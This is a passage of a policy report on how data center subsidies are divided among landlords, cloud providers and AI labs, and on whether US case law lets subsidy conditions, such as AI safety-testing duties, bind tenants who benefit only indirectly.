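The party that pays or receives money on paper may not be the one that ultimately loses or gains. *Who Pays Business Rates?* (Bond, Denny and colleagues, 1996) illustrates this with British National Insurance contributions, which employers and workers both pay. Employers care about the total cost of a worker, and workers care about take-home pay. If the government moved part of the charge from workers to employers, wages would eventually fall by the same amount, leaving both total cost and take-home pay unchanged.

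The same reasoning applies to a $10 million subsidy for data center space. If the state pays the tenant, the landlord can ask for more rent, and if it pays the landlord, the tenant can hold out for lower rent. Once they have had time to renegotiate, each should be as well off as if the state had paid the other.

### How a competitive market divides a subsidy

The division depends on how strongly each side responds to price. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount buyers want when the price rises by 1 percent. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value, without the minus sign. In a competitive market, where no single company can set the price:

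- Buyers' share of a subsidy = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

The formula follows because the amounts supplied and demanded must still match after the subsidy. Suppose a subsidy is worth 10 percent of the price, the supply elasticity is 0.25 and the demand elasticity is 1. If buyers pay 2 percent less, they want 2 percent more. Sellers then receive 8 percent more, including the subsidy, and offer 0.25 × 8 = 2 percent more. The two increases match, so buyers receive 2 of the 10 percentage points. The formula is exact only for small subsidies.

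Suppose a state spends $100 million subsidizing data center space, and the demand elasticity is again 1. The buyers are the tenants, and the sellers are the landlords and site owners.

- Sites are short of power (supply elasticity 0.25): buyers gain $100 million × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = $20 million
- Building is easy (supply elasticity 4): buyers gain $100 million × 4 ÷ 5 = $80 million

When developers can't build more, tenants compete for the same few buildings and bid up the rent until most of the subsidy goes to the owners. New space pushes rents down if developers can build freely.

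### Which elasticities fit data centers

Power shortages suggest that supply elasticity is currently low in many places. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) describes power and grid capacity as the main constraint on where companies build, but doesn't estimate an elasticity. Supply should become more elastic as utilities add plants and lines. A tenant signing a lease in 2032 might therefore get a larger share of a subsidy than one signing today, unless demand has become more elastic too.

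Economists disagree about how strongly demand for AI computing responds to price. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a modeling paper, uses elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing and electricity are a small part of what AI services are worth. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which studies cryptocurrencies whose computing also does useful work, assumes an elasticity above 1. Its reasoning is that cheaper AI makes new uses worthwhile. Both figures are assumptions, and the choice between them matters a great deal when supply is tight.

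| Demand elasticity | Buyers' gain from $100 million if sites are short of power | Buyers' gain if building is easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $56 million | $95 million |
| 0.7 | $26 million | $85 million |
| 1 | $20 million | $80 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $67 million |

These elasticities describe demand for AI computing as a whole. Demand for space in one county is much more elastic, because a tenant can go to another. With a local demand elasticity of 10, buyers would gain only $2 million if sites were short of power and $29 million if building were easy. A local subsidy therefore tends to enrich whoever owns the scarce local sites.

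A lab can use chips in another state almost as easily as chips nearby, so a neocloud in Texas competes with neoclouds in states that tax servers. One state's exemption can do little to lower the price they all charge. A nationwide benefit, such as the federal depreciation deduction, is more likely to lower it. But if the chipmaker can't increase its output, it can raise the price of chips and take part of the benefit.

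The formula also assumes that every seller gets the subsidy on everything it sells. This is roughly true of a state sales-tax exemption but not of an abatement that a city negotiates with one developer. In theory, if other developers set the market rent, that developer can charge the same rent and keep the whole tax break. It has to share the tax break only if it must lower its rent to win a tenant.

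### Leases, market power and middlemen

A lease can override these market forces for years. Under a triple-net lease, a property-tax cut goes to the tenant immediately. In the invented example, Birch Cloud gets the full $5 million a year, even if market forces would eventually leave it with only 20 percent, because Alder Properties can't raise the rent until the lease ends.

When the rent is fixed, the landlord keeps its other savings. If Alder borrows more cheaply or avoids sales tax on cooling equipment after signing the lease, Birch's rent stays the same. Under a lease like the one at Ellendale, where the landlord pays the property tax on the building, the landlord also keeps any saving on that tax.

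The terms of a triple-net lease can shift some of a tax cut back to the landlord. Nolo's *Commercial Triple Net Leases* explains that the lease for a shared building can divide the tax by the space tenants have rented or by all the rentable space. If half the building is empty, tenants get all of a tax cut under the first method and half under the second.

Some large tenants also negotiate a cap on how fast their tax charge can rise, according to *Tax Trauma*, an article from APTC, a network of property-tax lawyers. Such a cap could leave the landlord paying most of the tax increase when an abatement expires. Suppose Birch's lease outlasts the ten-year abatement and limits increases to 3 percent a year. When the tax rises from $5 million to $10 million, Birch, which benefited from the abatement, would pay $5.15 million that year, and Alder would pay the other $4.85 million.

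Market power also affects who gets the money. Suppose only one neocloud supplies a certain kind of capacity. Customers would take 100 units if they were free, and one fewer for every $1 added to the price. If each unit costs the neocloud $20, its most profitable price is $60. If a tax break lowers that cost to $10, its most profitable price falls to $55, so customers get half the saving on each unit. Competing suppliers with the same costs would have passed on all of it.

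The one-half figure applies only to this kind of demand. With other kinds, a monopolist can pass on more or less. A sold-out supplier such as CoreWeave may pass on none of the support, but Microsoft is such an important customer of CoreWeave that it may be able to demand a share when it negotiates a new contract.

The lab's share also shrinks with each company in the chain that keeps part of the subsidy. If a landlord passes on 60 percent of a $100 million subsidy, and a cloud company passes on 60 percent of what it gets, the landlord keeps $40 million, the cloud company keeps $24 million and the lab gets $36 million. With a third company keeping the same percentage, the lab would get less than $22 million. The lab may then pass some of its share on to its users through lower prices.

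If cloud companies compete hard and can all expand at the same cost, they have to pass nearly all of the public support on to their customers. The companies best placed to keep money are those that control something scarce, such as a power connection or a supply of the newest chips.

### What happened to rents when property taxes changed

British business rates are a useful comparison because the occupier pays them, as a tenant pays property tax under a triple-net lease. In 1990 the government replaced local tax rates in England and Wales with a national one and revalued every property for the first time since 1973. Some bills more than tripled, while others fell by over 70 percent. Bond and colleagues followed 2,964 rented properties from 1987 to 1992 to see how rents responded. They used valuers' yearly estimates of the market rent because landlords typically reviewed actual rents only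 every five years.

After two years, each extra £1 of tax on shops had lowered their estimated rent by 86p in London, 67p in the rest of the southeast and 45p elsewhere. If a tax cut works the same way, tenants would keep between 14p and 55p of each £1 after two years. They might eventually keep nothing, but the long-run estimates were very imprecise because there were less than three years of data after the reform.

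*Tax and Occupancy of Business Properties* (Lockwood, Simmler and Tam, 2024) studied tax cuts directly. From 2019, shops with an official rental value below £51,000 paid a third less in business rates. The paper compared similar properties on either side of this cutoff, before and after the relief began. Each £1 of relief raised the rent by between 70p and £1, so landlords captured most of the benefit.

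Landlords captured less of a relief that only small businesses could claim, an estimated 43 to 56 percent, perhaps because they couldn't charge the full amount when many possible tenants didn't qualify. A data center exemption with a high investment threshold is different because nearly every company that wants a building for AI would meet the threshold, so the landlord would know that all the serious bidders had the same tax break.

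These British results probably overstate what data center landlords capture where power is available. Britain's commercial floorspace had grown by only 0.5 percent in ten years, so supply was almost fixed, whereas American developers are adding data centers quickly. The results fit existing buildings with a grid connection better, because tenants can't easily get a connection elsewhere. Offices might resemble data centers more than shops do, but Bond and colleagues couldn't obtain a satisfactory estimate for offices.

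McDonald (1993), in *Incidence of the Property Tax on Commercial Real Estate*, compared individual office buildings in downtown Chicago in 1991 and found that tenants paid 45 percent of the differences in property tax through higher rents. *Property Tax Pass-Through to Renters* found that landlords in Berkeley, California, passed on 50 to 89 cents of each extra $1 of tax to new residential tenants. It used the tax increases that often follow a sale in California, which leave similar buildings with very different tax bills.

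Both American findings weaken the prediction that a developer with its own tax break will keep all of it. In a perfectly competitive market, a landlord with an unusually high tax bill couldn't charge more than its neighbors, yet the Berkeley landlords did. A developer with an unusually low bill might therefore charge its tenant less. But landlords may be quicker to pass on a cost than a saving, and Oracle bargains very differently from an apartment tenant.

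### What happened to the price of land

A landowner can also benefit by selling. The 2017 federal tax law offered tax breaks to people who invested in selected low-income areas called Opportunity Zones. The program covered roughly 8,800 of about 42,000 eligible census tracts. To qualify, a buyer of an existing property had to spend at least as much on improving it as on buying it.

Sage, Langen and van de Minne (2023), in *Where is the opportunity in opportunity zones?*, compared commercial property sales in the chosen tracts with sales in eligible tracts that officials had not chosen. Prices rose by 7 to 20 percent for properties that qualified for the tax breaks and by up to 37 percent for vacant land. Land values in general showed little sign of increasing, so the higher prices seem to reflect the tax breaks rather than hopes for the neighborhood.

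The sellers probably didn't capture the whole benefit. Under a formula in the 2021 version of Sage and colleagues' paper, an investor with a 21 percent tax rate, a 6 percent discount rate and property growing in value by 4 percent a year would gain about 15 percent of the total investment. Investors had to spend at least half of the total on improvements, so the gain is at least 31 percent of the purchase price. A 20 percent price increase would therefore give the seller at most about two-thirds of the benefit, and a 7 percent increase less than a quarter. Some buyers had no previous capital gains to shelter, which may be why prices didn't rise further.

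Land is a much smaller part of an AI data center's cost. If OpenAI's planned Effingham County campus cost as much per megawatt as Microsoft's Abilene expansion, building it would take about $120 billion, and the land OpenAI bought for it would be less than 1 percent of that. A tax break worth 1 percent of the project would exceed the price of the land, so a seller could multiply its profit by capturing a small part of the tax break and leaving most of it to the buyer.

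The seller can charge for a tax break only if buyers expect it at the time of the sale. Anyone who buys the land later pays for the expected benefit in the price. Bond and colleagues describe the same effect for tax increases, where the loss falls on whoever owns the property when the news arrives. If a state repealed its exemption, the current owner could lose money even though a previous owner had received the gain.

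*Capitalists, Workers and Landlords* (Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) estimates who bears the burden of Germany's local tax on business profits, using more than 17,000 changes in the tax together with property listings, wages and reported profits. Four years after a town raised the tax by one percentage point, commercial property prices were about 2 percent lower. Firm owners bore 58 percent of the burden, commercial property owners 20 percent, residential landowners 12 percent and workers 11 percent.

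Firm owners bore almost all of the burden in the first year, before it gradually shifted, mostly to commercial landowners. This agrees with the British evidence that rents take years to adjust. But the shares depend heavily on the model. *Pricing in the taxman*, a version from May 2025, estimated that commercial landowners bore about 40 percent and firm owners about 36 percent. An estimate that can halve between drafts of the same study is a weak basis for working out who gains from a data center subsidy. Data centers also employ few people for their cost, so workers would probably get a smaller share of the subsidy than they would in the general economy.

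### The missing estimate for data centers

Researchers don't appear to have published any estimates in 2025 or 2026 of how landlords, cloud companies and labs divide a data center subsidy, or of how much such subsidies lower the price of computing. The closest attempts use figures from the wider economy. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft by a summer intern at the American Institute for Economic Research, applies shares from a study of state corporate taxes and assigns 30 to 35 percent of the benefit to workers, which seems too high for data centers.

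Minnesota law requires an incidence analysis, which estimates who ultimately benefits, for the state's large tax breaks. Justice and Shepherd (2025), who reviewed the data center exemption in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, had no such analysis for data centers, so they assumed that the exemption's benefits follow the general pattern for sales taxes on businesses. People outside Minnesota bear about a third of those taxes, and the highest-earning tenth of households bears more than a fifth. Those shares describe households, so they can't show whether a cloud company passed its savings on to an AI lab.

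Justice and Shepherd estimated that the exemption caused 50 percent of data center construction in 2013 but only 24 percent in 2024, as other states offered competing tax breaks. A similar evaluation for the State of Georgia attributed 30 percent to that state's exemption, although a 2022 study had assumed 90 percent. Where a company would have built anyway, the exemption adds no space that could push rents down, so the first company to receive the money can more easily keep it.

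Cost estimates put a rough limit on what labs could gain. TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* relays reporting by The Information that losing sales-tax exemptions could raise the cost of data centers by 7 percent or more. If an exemption saves 7 percent and buyers get 20 to 80 percent of the saving, as in the $100 million example, their price falls by 1.4 to 5.6 percent. A lab spending $10 billion a year on computing would save $140 million to $560 million, less whatever its suppliers kept. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* found a smaller benefit overall, with state incentives equal to about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with the largest data centers.

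The repeals of 2026 could provide a better answer. Researchers could compare new leases and compute contracts before and after the change in a state that ended its exemption with similar ones in a state that kept it. If rents for comparable buildings fell in the first state, landlords had been keeping part of the benefit. If customers there began paying more for the same chips, the exemption had been lowering their price. Older contracts would be less useful because many fixed their prices before the repeal. The researchers would also need access to confidential prices.

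## Do conditions bind those who benefit indirectly? Court rulings

Even if researchers could prove that a subsidy lowered the price a lab pays, that alone wouldn't give the lab any obligation to the government. The Supreme Court has ruled three times on whether a condition on federal money binds an organization that the government didn't pay directly. The cases concern a college, the airlines and a sports association, but their reasoning would also apply to a lab that rents a subsidized building.

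### Federal money as a contract

Pennhurst was a state institution in Pennsylvania for people with intellectual disabilities. A resident sued over conditions there, relying partly on a federal law that gave states money for disability services and listed patients' rights. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the list did not create a right to "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" environment. The Court assumed that Congress would not impose such large costs on states without saying so explicitly.

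The Court compared a spending law to a contract, in which states accept federal conditions in return for money. According to a publisher's summary of *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman*, a state must accept the terms voluntarily and knowingly, so Congress has to set them out unambiguously. The Court later applied this reasoning to private organizations.

A law that funded data centers "to promote safe AI" would therefore probably not oblige anyone to test a model. Congress would have to specify which models must be tested and by whom. It would have to do this before recipients took the money, because the Court said in *Pennhurst* that Congress can't surprise states with new conditions afterward. Constellation could make a similar argument if Congress tried to add a duty about AI models to the company's 2025 loan for the Crane reactor.

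Local tax abatements are contracts under state law, so a county would have even more trouble than Congress arguing that an agreement with a landlord also binds the tenant.

### A college bound through its students

Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, refused all direct government aid in order to avoid federal oversight. But many of its students paid for their education with federal grants. In 1977 the government asked the college to sign a promise to comply with Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education programs "receiving Federal financial assistance". The college refused, and the government moved to cut off the students' grants.

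In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), all nine justices agreed that the college received federal aid through its students. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Title IX doesn't distinguish between direct and indirect aid, and Congress created the student grants in the same 1972 act. Students also had to spend the grants on education, so the Court concluded that Congress clearly meant the money to reach colleges.

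The government could end the aid just because the college wouldn't sign, without first finding any discrimination. The college argued that this violated its First Amendment rights, but the Court answered that the college was free to turn the aid down.

A data center subsidy would fit this ruling if the landlord merely passed the money along, as the students did. In the invented example, suppose a federal program paid Alder Properties $5 million a year that it could use only to lower the price of Cedar AI's computing. Cedar would resemble the college, even though Alder received the money. But if Alder could spend the money on anything, and Cedar's price happened to fall, Cedar would have a good argument that it had received nothing from the government.

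Six justices limited Title IX's coverage to the college's financial aid office, because most federal aid has "economic ripple effects" that are hard to trace through an institution. Congress overrode that part of the ruling with the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, so aid to any part of a college now brings the whole college under Title IX.

For most private companies outside fields such as education and health care, the 1987 act generally covers only the plant or separate facility that received the aid, unless the aid goes to the company as a whole. If Congress used the same wording for AI, a condition could cover a lab's data center in Texas but not the California office where its staff decide when to release a model.

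Agencies can enforce Title IX through grants, loans and contracts, but not through a contract of "insurance or guaranty". This exception could matter for power plants, because the Energy Department's recent power loans combine a Treasury loan with a department guarantee. If Congress copied this wording, a borrower might claim the exception. Congress could avoid the dispute by saying in the law that its conditions cover guarantees.

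### Airlines and the airports they use

The closest precedent for a lab in a subsidized building is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986). A 1973 law prohibited disability discrimination in any program receiving federal financial assistance. Federal grants helped airports buy land and build terminals and runways. Three disability groups argued that, because of this aid, the law covered every commercial airline, including those that received no subsidy themselves.

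The Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Congress had given the grants to airport operators, and "[n]ot a single penny" went to the airlines. The groups had argued that the airports converted the cash into runways and gave those to the airlines. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, thought this confused the aid's intended beneficiaries with its recipients.

Powell relied on the contract comparison. An airport could avoid the duty by refusing the grant, but an airline had no grant to refuse. He also worried that if using a federally funded runway bound an airline, using a federally funded highway would bind every trucking company.

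The groups also pointed to air traffic control, which cost the government about $2 billion a year. The Court held that this wasn't financial assistance to anyone, because the government ran the system itself.

A lab that rents space in a subsidized data center is in much the same position as the airlines. The landlord accepted the money and could have refused it, while the lab only uses what the landlord built. A lab that buys computing from a neocloud is even further removed from the subsidy, since it may have no contract with the landlord.

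### Where a data center differs from an airport

Powell's worry about unlimited coverage is less convincing for a data center with one user. An airport serves many airlines and thousands of other businesses, whereas a county may know which lab will use a new campus. A rule that bound only the main user of a subsidized data center would not extend to every company that benefits from AI. The contract argument would still apply, though, because a lab the county can identify still hasn't agreed to the conditions.

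A lab may also have far more influence over a subsidy than an airline has over a runway grant. OpenAI has invested in SB Energy, its landlord in Ohio, and a lab's lease can help a developer borrow money for construction. If a lab helped negotiate a federal grant and had a contract entitling it to the full saving, the government could argue that the landlord was only passing the money along. That would bring the case closer to *Grove City*, but the government would still find it difficult to win if Congress had written the grant program for landlords.

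In a footnote, the Court explained that assistance need not be money, and that the recipient is whoever gets the thing of value that the grant law provides. A lab would thus be a recipient if a federal program provided it with free computer time or land below the market price. At a federal site such as the one in Pike County, Ohio, who counts as a recipient would depend mainly on whether the government had transferred something valuable to the developer or to the lab.

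Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, saw airlines as gatekeepers, since a disabled passenger gets little from an accessible airport if no airline will let them board. This argument would work for an AI program meant to give the public access to models, since a lab decides who can use its models and on what terms. It is weaker for a subsidy meant to bring jobs or tax revenue, because a county can receive those benefits without the lab giving anyone access to a model.

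Marshall also proposed using the airports' leases to solve the problem. The Transportation Department could require each airport that took federal money to have its airlines promise to serve disabled passengers properly. A department official had told Congress in 1984 that the department already had this power. The majority didn't rule on the idea, so the decision leaves room for a similar clause in a data center lease, if the agency has legal authority to require one.

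### Dues, control and other routes to coverage

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Smith* (1999) concerned money that had passed through another organization. Renee Smith had played volleyball at St. Bonaventure University, and the NCAA, which sets the rules for college sports, refused to let her keep playing while she studied for postgraduate degrees elsewhere. She sued under Title IX, claiming that the NCAA granted more exceptions to men. A lower court held that Title IX applied to the NCAA because it collected dues from colleges that received federal money.

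The Court unanimously disagreed. Students at Grove City had paid their college with federal grants set aside for that purpose, but Smith hadn't claimed that colleges paid their NCAA dues with federal money set aside for dues. The dues showed at most that the NCAA benefited indirectly from federal aid to its members.

The same reasoning would protect a company that sells to a subsidized data center. Nvidia would not become a recipient just because a neocloud with a federal grant bought its chips. A lab that rents the chips would have a better defense than the NCAA did, because it pays the subsidized company and gets no money back.

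But the Court left open a theory that could cover some labs. Smith and the federal government both argued that if a recipient hands control of a funded program to another organization, that organization should be covered even if it receives no money. Later in 1999, a federal appeals court rejected a version of this argument in *Cureton v. NCAA*. It reasoned that colleges still decided which of their students could play, even though the NCAA could penalize colleges that broke its rules.

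A lab that leases a finished building had no control over the construction that a federal grant paid for. The theory would fit better if the lab had designed the campus and directed the work, as OpenAI says it is doing in Effingham County, Georgia. Even then, the government would have to show that the lab controlled the funded project itself and wasn't merely an important customer.

An organization can also become a recipient through an unrelated program. The plaintiffs in a newer lawsuit over the NCAA's sex-based eligibility rules claim that the NCAA receives federal assistance through a concussion-research partnership with the Defense Department. The judge dismissed most of their claims but let this one continue, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A lab with a federal research grant might likewise be a recipient regardless of who owned its data centers, although a condition might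 then apply to only part of its work.

Selling the data center could also transfer the duty. The ACLU's *Amicus Brief NCAA v. R.M. Smith* argued that Title IX covers a recipient's successors and anyone to whom it transfers its position. A lab that bought a subsidized campus and took over the grant agreement would probably inherit the landlord's duties, but a lab that only rented the chips would not take the landlord's place.

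### Whether a tax break is federal aid

Much of the support for data centers comes through the tax system, and courts have disagreed about whether a tax benefit makes its beneficiary a recipient of federal assistance. Clark Hill's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Contours of Laws Applicable to Tax Exempt Entities* contrasts two rulings. In 1972, *McGlotten v. Connally* treated some tax benefits as federal assistance under civil rights law. A 2001 ruling held that tax-exempt status alone was not enough for Title IX to apply.

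The most important recent decision is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Donna Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association* (2024). A former student sued a private school under Title IX, and a lower court held that the school's exemption from federal income tax made it a recipient of federal financial assistance. The appeals court reversed. According to Venable's *Title IX and Tax-Exempt Status* (2024), it held that federal financial assistance means a transfer of funds from the government, which a tax exemption does not involve.

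The decision binds federal trial courts in five states, including Virginia, the country's largest data center market. Faegre Drinker's *Fourth Circuit's Buettner-Hartsoe Ruling and Its Potential Effect on Race-Conscious Criteria* points out that the decision doesn't bind parties elsewhere and that the Supreme Court could still take up the question.

On this reasoning, a neocloud that deducts the full cost of its chips in the first year is not a recipient of federal assistance, and its customers certainly aren't. State sales-tax exemptions are not federal aid under either view. Tax breaks therefore don't trigger laws that apply automatically to anyone receiving federal assistance.

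Legislators can still write conditions into the tax break itself. In 2022 Congress made several energy tax credits five times larger for projects that met wage and apprenticeship rules. It could similarly offer a larger deduction for chips used only by labs that had accepted certain safety duties. The chip owner would then have a financial reason to get its customers to accept those duties, even though the customers would not count as recipients.

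### What the government may ask for

A condition can be unlawful even if a company agreed to it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded work against HIV and AIDS overseas but required recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several recipients feared the policy would alienate people they were trying to help and restrict what they could say in work they paid for themselves.

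The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. The government may decide which activities its money pays for, and the groups hadn't challenged a separate rule against spending the grants on promoting prostitution. But the government may not use the money to control what a group says outside the funded program. The condition was unlawful even though the groups were free to refuse the grant, while a similar freedom had counted against Grove City College.

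For an AI lab, much would depend on whether a condition regulated speech and how far it extended beyond the subsidized work. A duty to protect model weights stored in a subsidized building mainly concerns conduct at that site. A duty to publish safety tests for every model the lab makes, including models trained elsewhere, would require speech about work the subsidy didn't fund. Courts often let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, so a lab that challenged this duty wouldn't necessarily win. It would also be hard to separate subsidized work from other work if the lab trained one model at several sites and only one was subsidized.

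Conditions on local tax breaks have similar limits. California once required veterans who claimed a property-tax exemption to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against the state because it had made the veterans prove that their speech was lawful. The Court recognized that denying a tax exemption because of someone's speech can work like a fine. A county therefore could not defend a condition on a lab's speech simply by calling the abatement a privilege.

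States face a further limit where federal law already governs a subject. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the policy in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) because it added a state punishment to the federal system. The Court rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers, and found that the policy's purpose was to regulate labor relations.

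*Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) applied this principle to subsidies. California had barred employers from using certain state funds to promote or oppose unions. The Court struck down the restriction by seven votes to two because Congress had meant to leave that debate open, even though California restricted only the use of its own money. A state has more freedom when it acts like an ordinary buyer or property owner, for example by setting terms to get its own construction project finished on time.

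A state that bought AI services could probably require tests of the model it planned to use. If it required tests of all of a lab's models in return for a tax break on a building, it would look much more like a regulator. *Gould* and *Brown* don't block such a condition today, because Congress has passed no law for frontier AI comparable to federal labor law. They would become a serious obstacle if Congress passed one that displaced state rules.

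### Federal preemption in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that broadly overrides state AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to limit those laws through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to deny certain broadband funds to states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

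An executive order can't by itself cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would override conflicting state AI rules. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the commission lacks this power. In May, Colorado replaced its main AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

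The order could still discourage a state from attaching AI conditions to data center subsidies. It directs federal agencies to consider withholding other grants unless states agree not to enforce AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A state that requires safety tests at one campus might therefore lose unrelated federal money. States might cite *Pennhurst* to defend their broadband funds, because Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without a clear condition about AI laws.

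The order gives state laws on data centers more leeway than state laws on AI models. It told officials to draft a national AI law but not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A subsidy condition about water or backup power would easily fit that exception. If a condition required model testing, a state would argue that it concerned data center infrastructure, while a lab would argue that it regulated AI development. The exception covers only the proposed legislation, so it wouldn't stop the task force from suing.

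Congress is also considering less preemption than it was earlier in the year. A House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but by November one of its sponsors wanted to let stronger state laws stand.

### How to bind the lab anyway

The simplest way around the recipient rule is to have the lab itself sign an agreement. A county could refuse Alder's tax abatement until Cedar promised in writing to publish its safety tests, and could cancel the abatement if Cedar broke the promise. The county would also need a rule for later users, because a data center's user can change, as it did when Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion.

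If the user isn't known yet, the government can require the landlord to include a flow-down clause in future leases and compute contracts. This is close to what Marshall proposed for airports. The clause could also let the government enforce the duty against the lab directly instead of relying on the landlord to do it.

Congress can also regulate labs directly instead of attaching conditions to subsidies. Later in 1986, after the airlines won their case, it passed the Air Carrier Access Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by all commercial airlines, whether or not they receive federal money, according to DREDF's *U.S. Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America*. DREDF, a disability rights group, had worked to get the law passed. A similar law for AI would also cover labs in unsubsidized buildings, so a lab couldn't avoid it by changing landlords.

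## Conditions written to reach tenants

Virginia shares its sales-tax exemption with data center tenants that sign up to their landlord's promises to the state, which is a precedent for asking AI labs to do the same. In January 2025 President Biden ordered two departments to put terms about AI models into leases of federal land. The Commerce Department has also proposed or imposed requirements for data center operators based on who their customers are.

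### Virginia's Participation Certificate

A landlord that rents space to several companies signs the *Memorandum of Understanding Data Center Retail Sales & Use Tax Exemption* of the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's economic development agency. In the June 2025 version, the landlord agrees that it and its participating tenants will together invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs, each paying at least 1.5 times the local average wage. Where unemployment and poverty are above the state average, the minimums fall to $70 million and 10 jobs. In return, the landlord and those tenants can buy servers, chillers, generators and similar equipment without paying sales tax.

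An AI data center easily meets the investment target. At the expected cost of Microsoft's expansion in Abilene, $150 million would pay for only about 4 megawatts, so the jobs target is more likely to matter.

A tenant that wants the exemption signs a Participation Certificate with the landlord. The tenant thereby accepts the tenants' obligations in the main agreement "as if it were an original signatory" and acknowledges that the state can enforce repayment against it. The tenant must keep records of its investment, jobs and tax savings, show them to the landlord on request, and let local officials release its tax information to the agency. The state's tax department then gives the tenant its own exemption certificate. A subtenant can join by signing a similar document, so the obligations can pass down more than one level.

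This avoids the difficulty in the Supreme Court's airline case, where the airlines had no grant that they could refuse. A Virginia tenant can refuse the exemption, but to receive it, the tenant must sign an agreement that includes the duties.

The landlord reports the group's progress each October and files a final report within 90 days of the deadline. The agency and the tax department check the figures against local tax records and employers' payroll filings with the Virginia Employment Commission. They can also ask for invoices or an audit. If the group misses a target, the landlord and every tenant must stop using the exemption and repay what each has saved. Any that repay late owe interest from the date of each purchase.

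The companies must meet the targets together, but if they fall short, each repays only its own savings. Suppose Alder's building in the invented example is in Virginia, and Birch buys $2 billion of chips for it. At an assumed tax rate of 5 percent, Birch saves $100 million. Birch creates the 10 jobs it expected to, but Alder and its other tenants create only 35, so the group is five jobs short. Birch must still repay all $100 million, and Alder must repay the $10 million it saved on cooling equipment.

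Hiring five more people at $150,000 each would have cost Birch $750,000 a year. A collective target gives a large tenant a strong reason to make up for the others' failures. But such a target would work poorly for a duty about AI models, because one lab can't publish another lab's safety tests.

The state also needs the tenant to be able to pay. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership's fiscal year 2022 guide, *Virginia Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Information Packet*, required the landlord to agree that the state would receive at least $7.5 million of any repayment, or the full amount if that was smaller. The repayment section of the 2025 agreement has no such term. Even under the old term, the landlord's promise would have covered only a small part of Birch's debt.

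Most of the state's leverage ends early. According to the 2022 guide, the deadline is typically three years after the start, while the exemption runs until June 2035. (The 2025 form gives the end date as June 30, 2025, probably by mistake, since that is only a week after the form's own date.) A group that has met its targets still files yearly reports, but the agency can't revoke the exemption based on their contents. A company could therefore buy a second generation of chips tax-free with no further risk of repayment. A duty to test each new model would have to last much longer, probably for as long as the lab used the site.

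Under the 2022 guide, a tenant could also sign the certificate late and claim refunds on equipment it had bought since the date of the landlord's agreement. This does little harm when the promise is a total number of jobs by a certain date. But if the promise concerned safety tests, a company could release a model without testing it, sign the certificate a year later and still get the exemption for the earlier period. A state could prevent this by starting the exemption on the day the tenant signs.

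Virginia's agreement would make it easier for the state to add new conditions, because any change the legislature makes to the exemption law automatically amends existing agreements. Virginia's landlords, and probably their tenants, have therefore agreed in advance that their terms can change, whereas Michigan would have trouble adding duties to Green Chile's 19-year electricity contract. A company could still argue that it had agreed to changes in a tax break, not to rules about AI. It could also stop claiming the exemption on new equipment, though the agreement doesn't make clear whether that would free it from a new duty attached to equipment it already had.

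Labs can mostly stay out of this arrangement. A company is a tenant under the agreement only if it has the right to occupy part of the data center. A lab that buys computing capacity from a neocloud has no such right and no equipment purchases to exempt. The agreement treats customers as outsiders and doesn't count their employees toward the jobs target. Birch would therefore sign the certificate, but Cedar would not.

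Virginia's exemption covers leased as well as purchased equipment. A lab that rented space there for chips it had bought or leased itself, as Anthropic does under Anthropic Direct, might therefore have to sign a certificate to get the exemption. The state would then have a signed agreement with a frontier lab, though at present it would cover only investment, jobs and records.

Virginia's main public report on the exemption must leave out any figures that could identify a company, and public accounts don't show whether a tenant has ever had to repay. The state has shown that it can get tenants to sign in return for a tax break, but whether it would collect $100 million from one of them is much less certain.

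### Model terms in leases of federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites suitable for a frontier AI data center, meaning one that could develop a model near or beyond the state of the art. The departments were to choose developers by the end of June 2025, and the data centers were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

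The government was offering developers sites and faster federal permits. In return, they would have had to pay fair market value for the land, cover the cost of environmental reviews and new transmission, and obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

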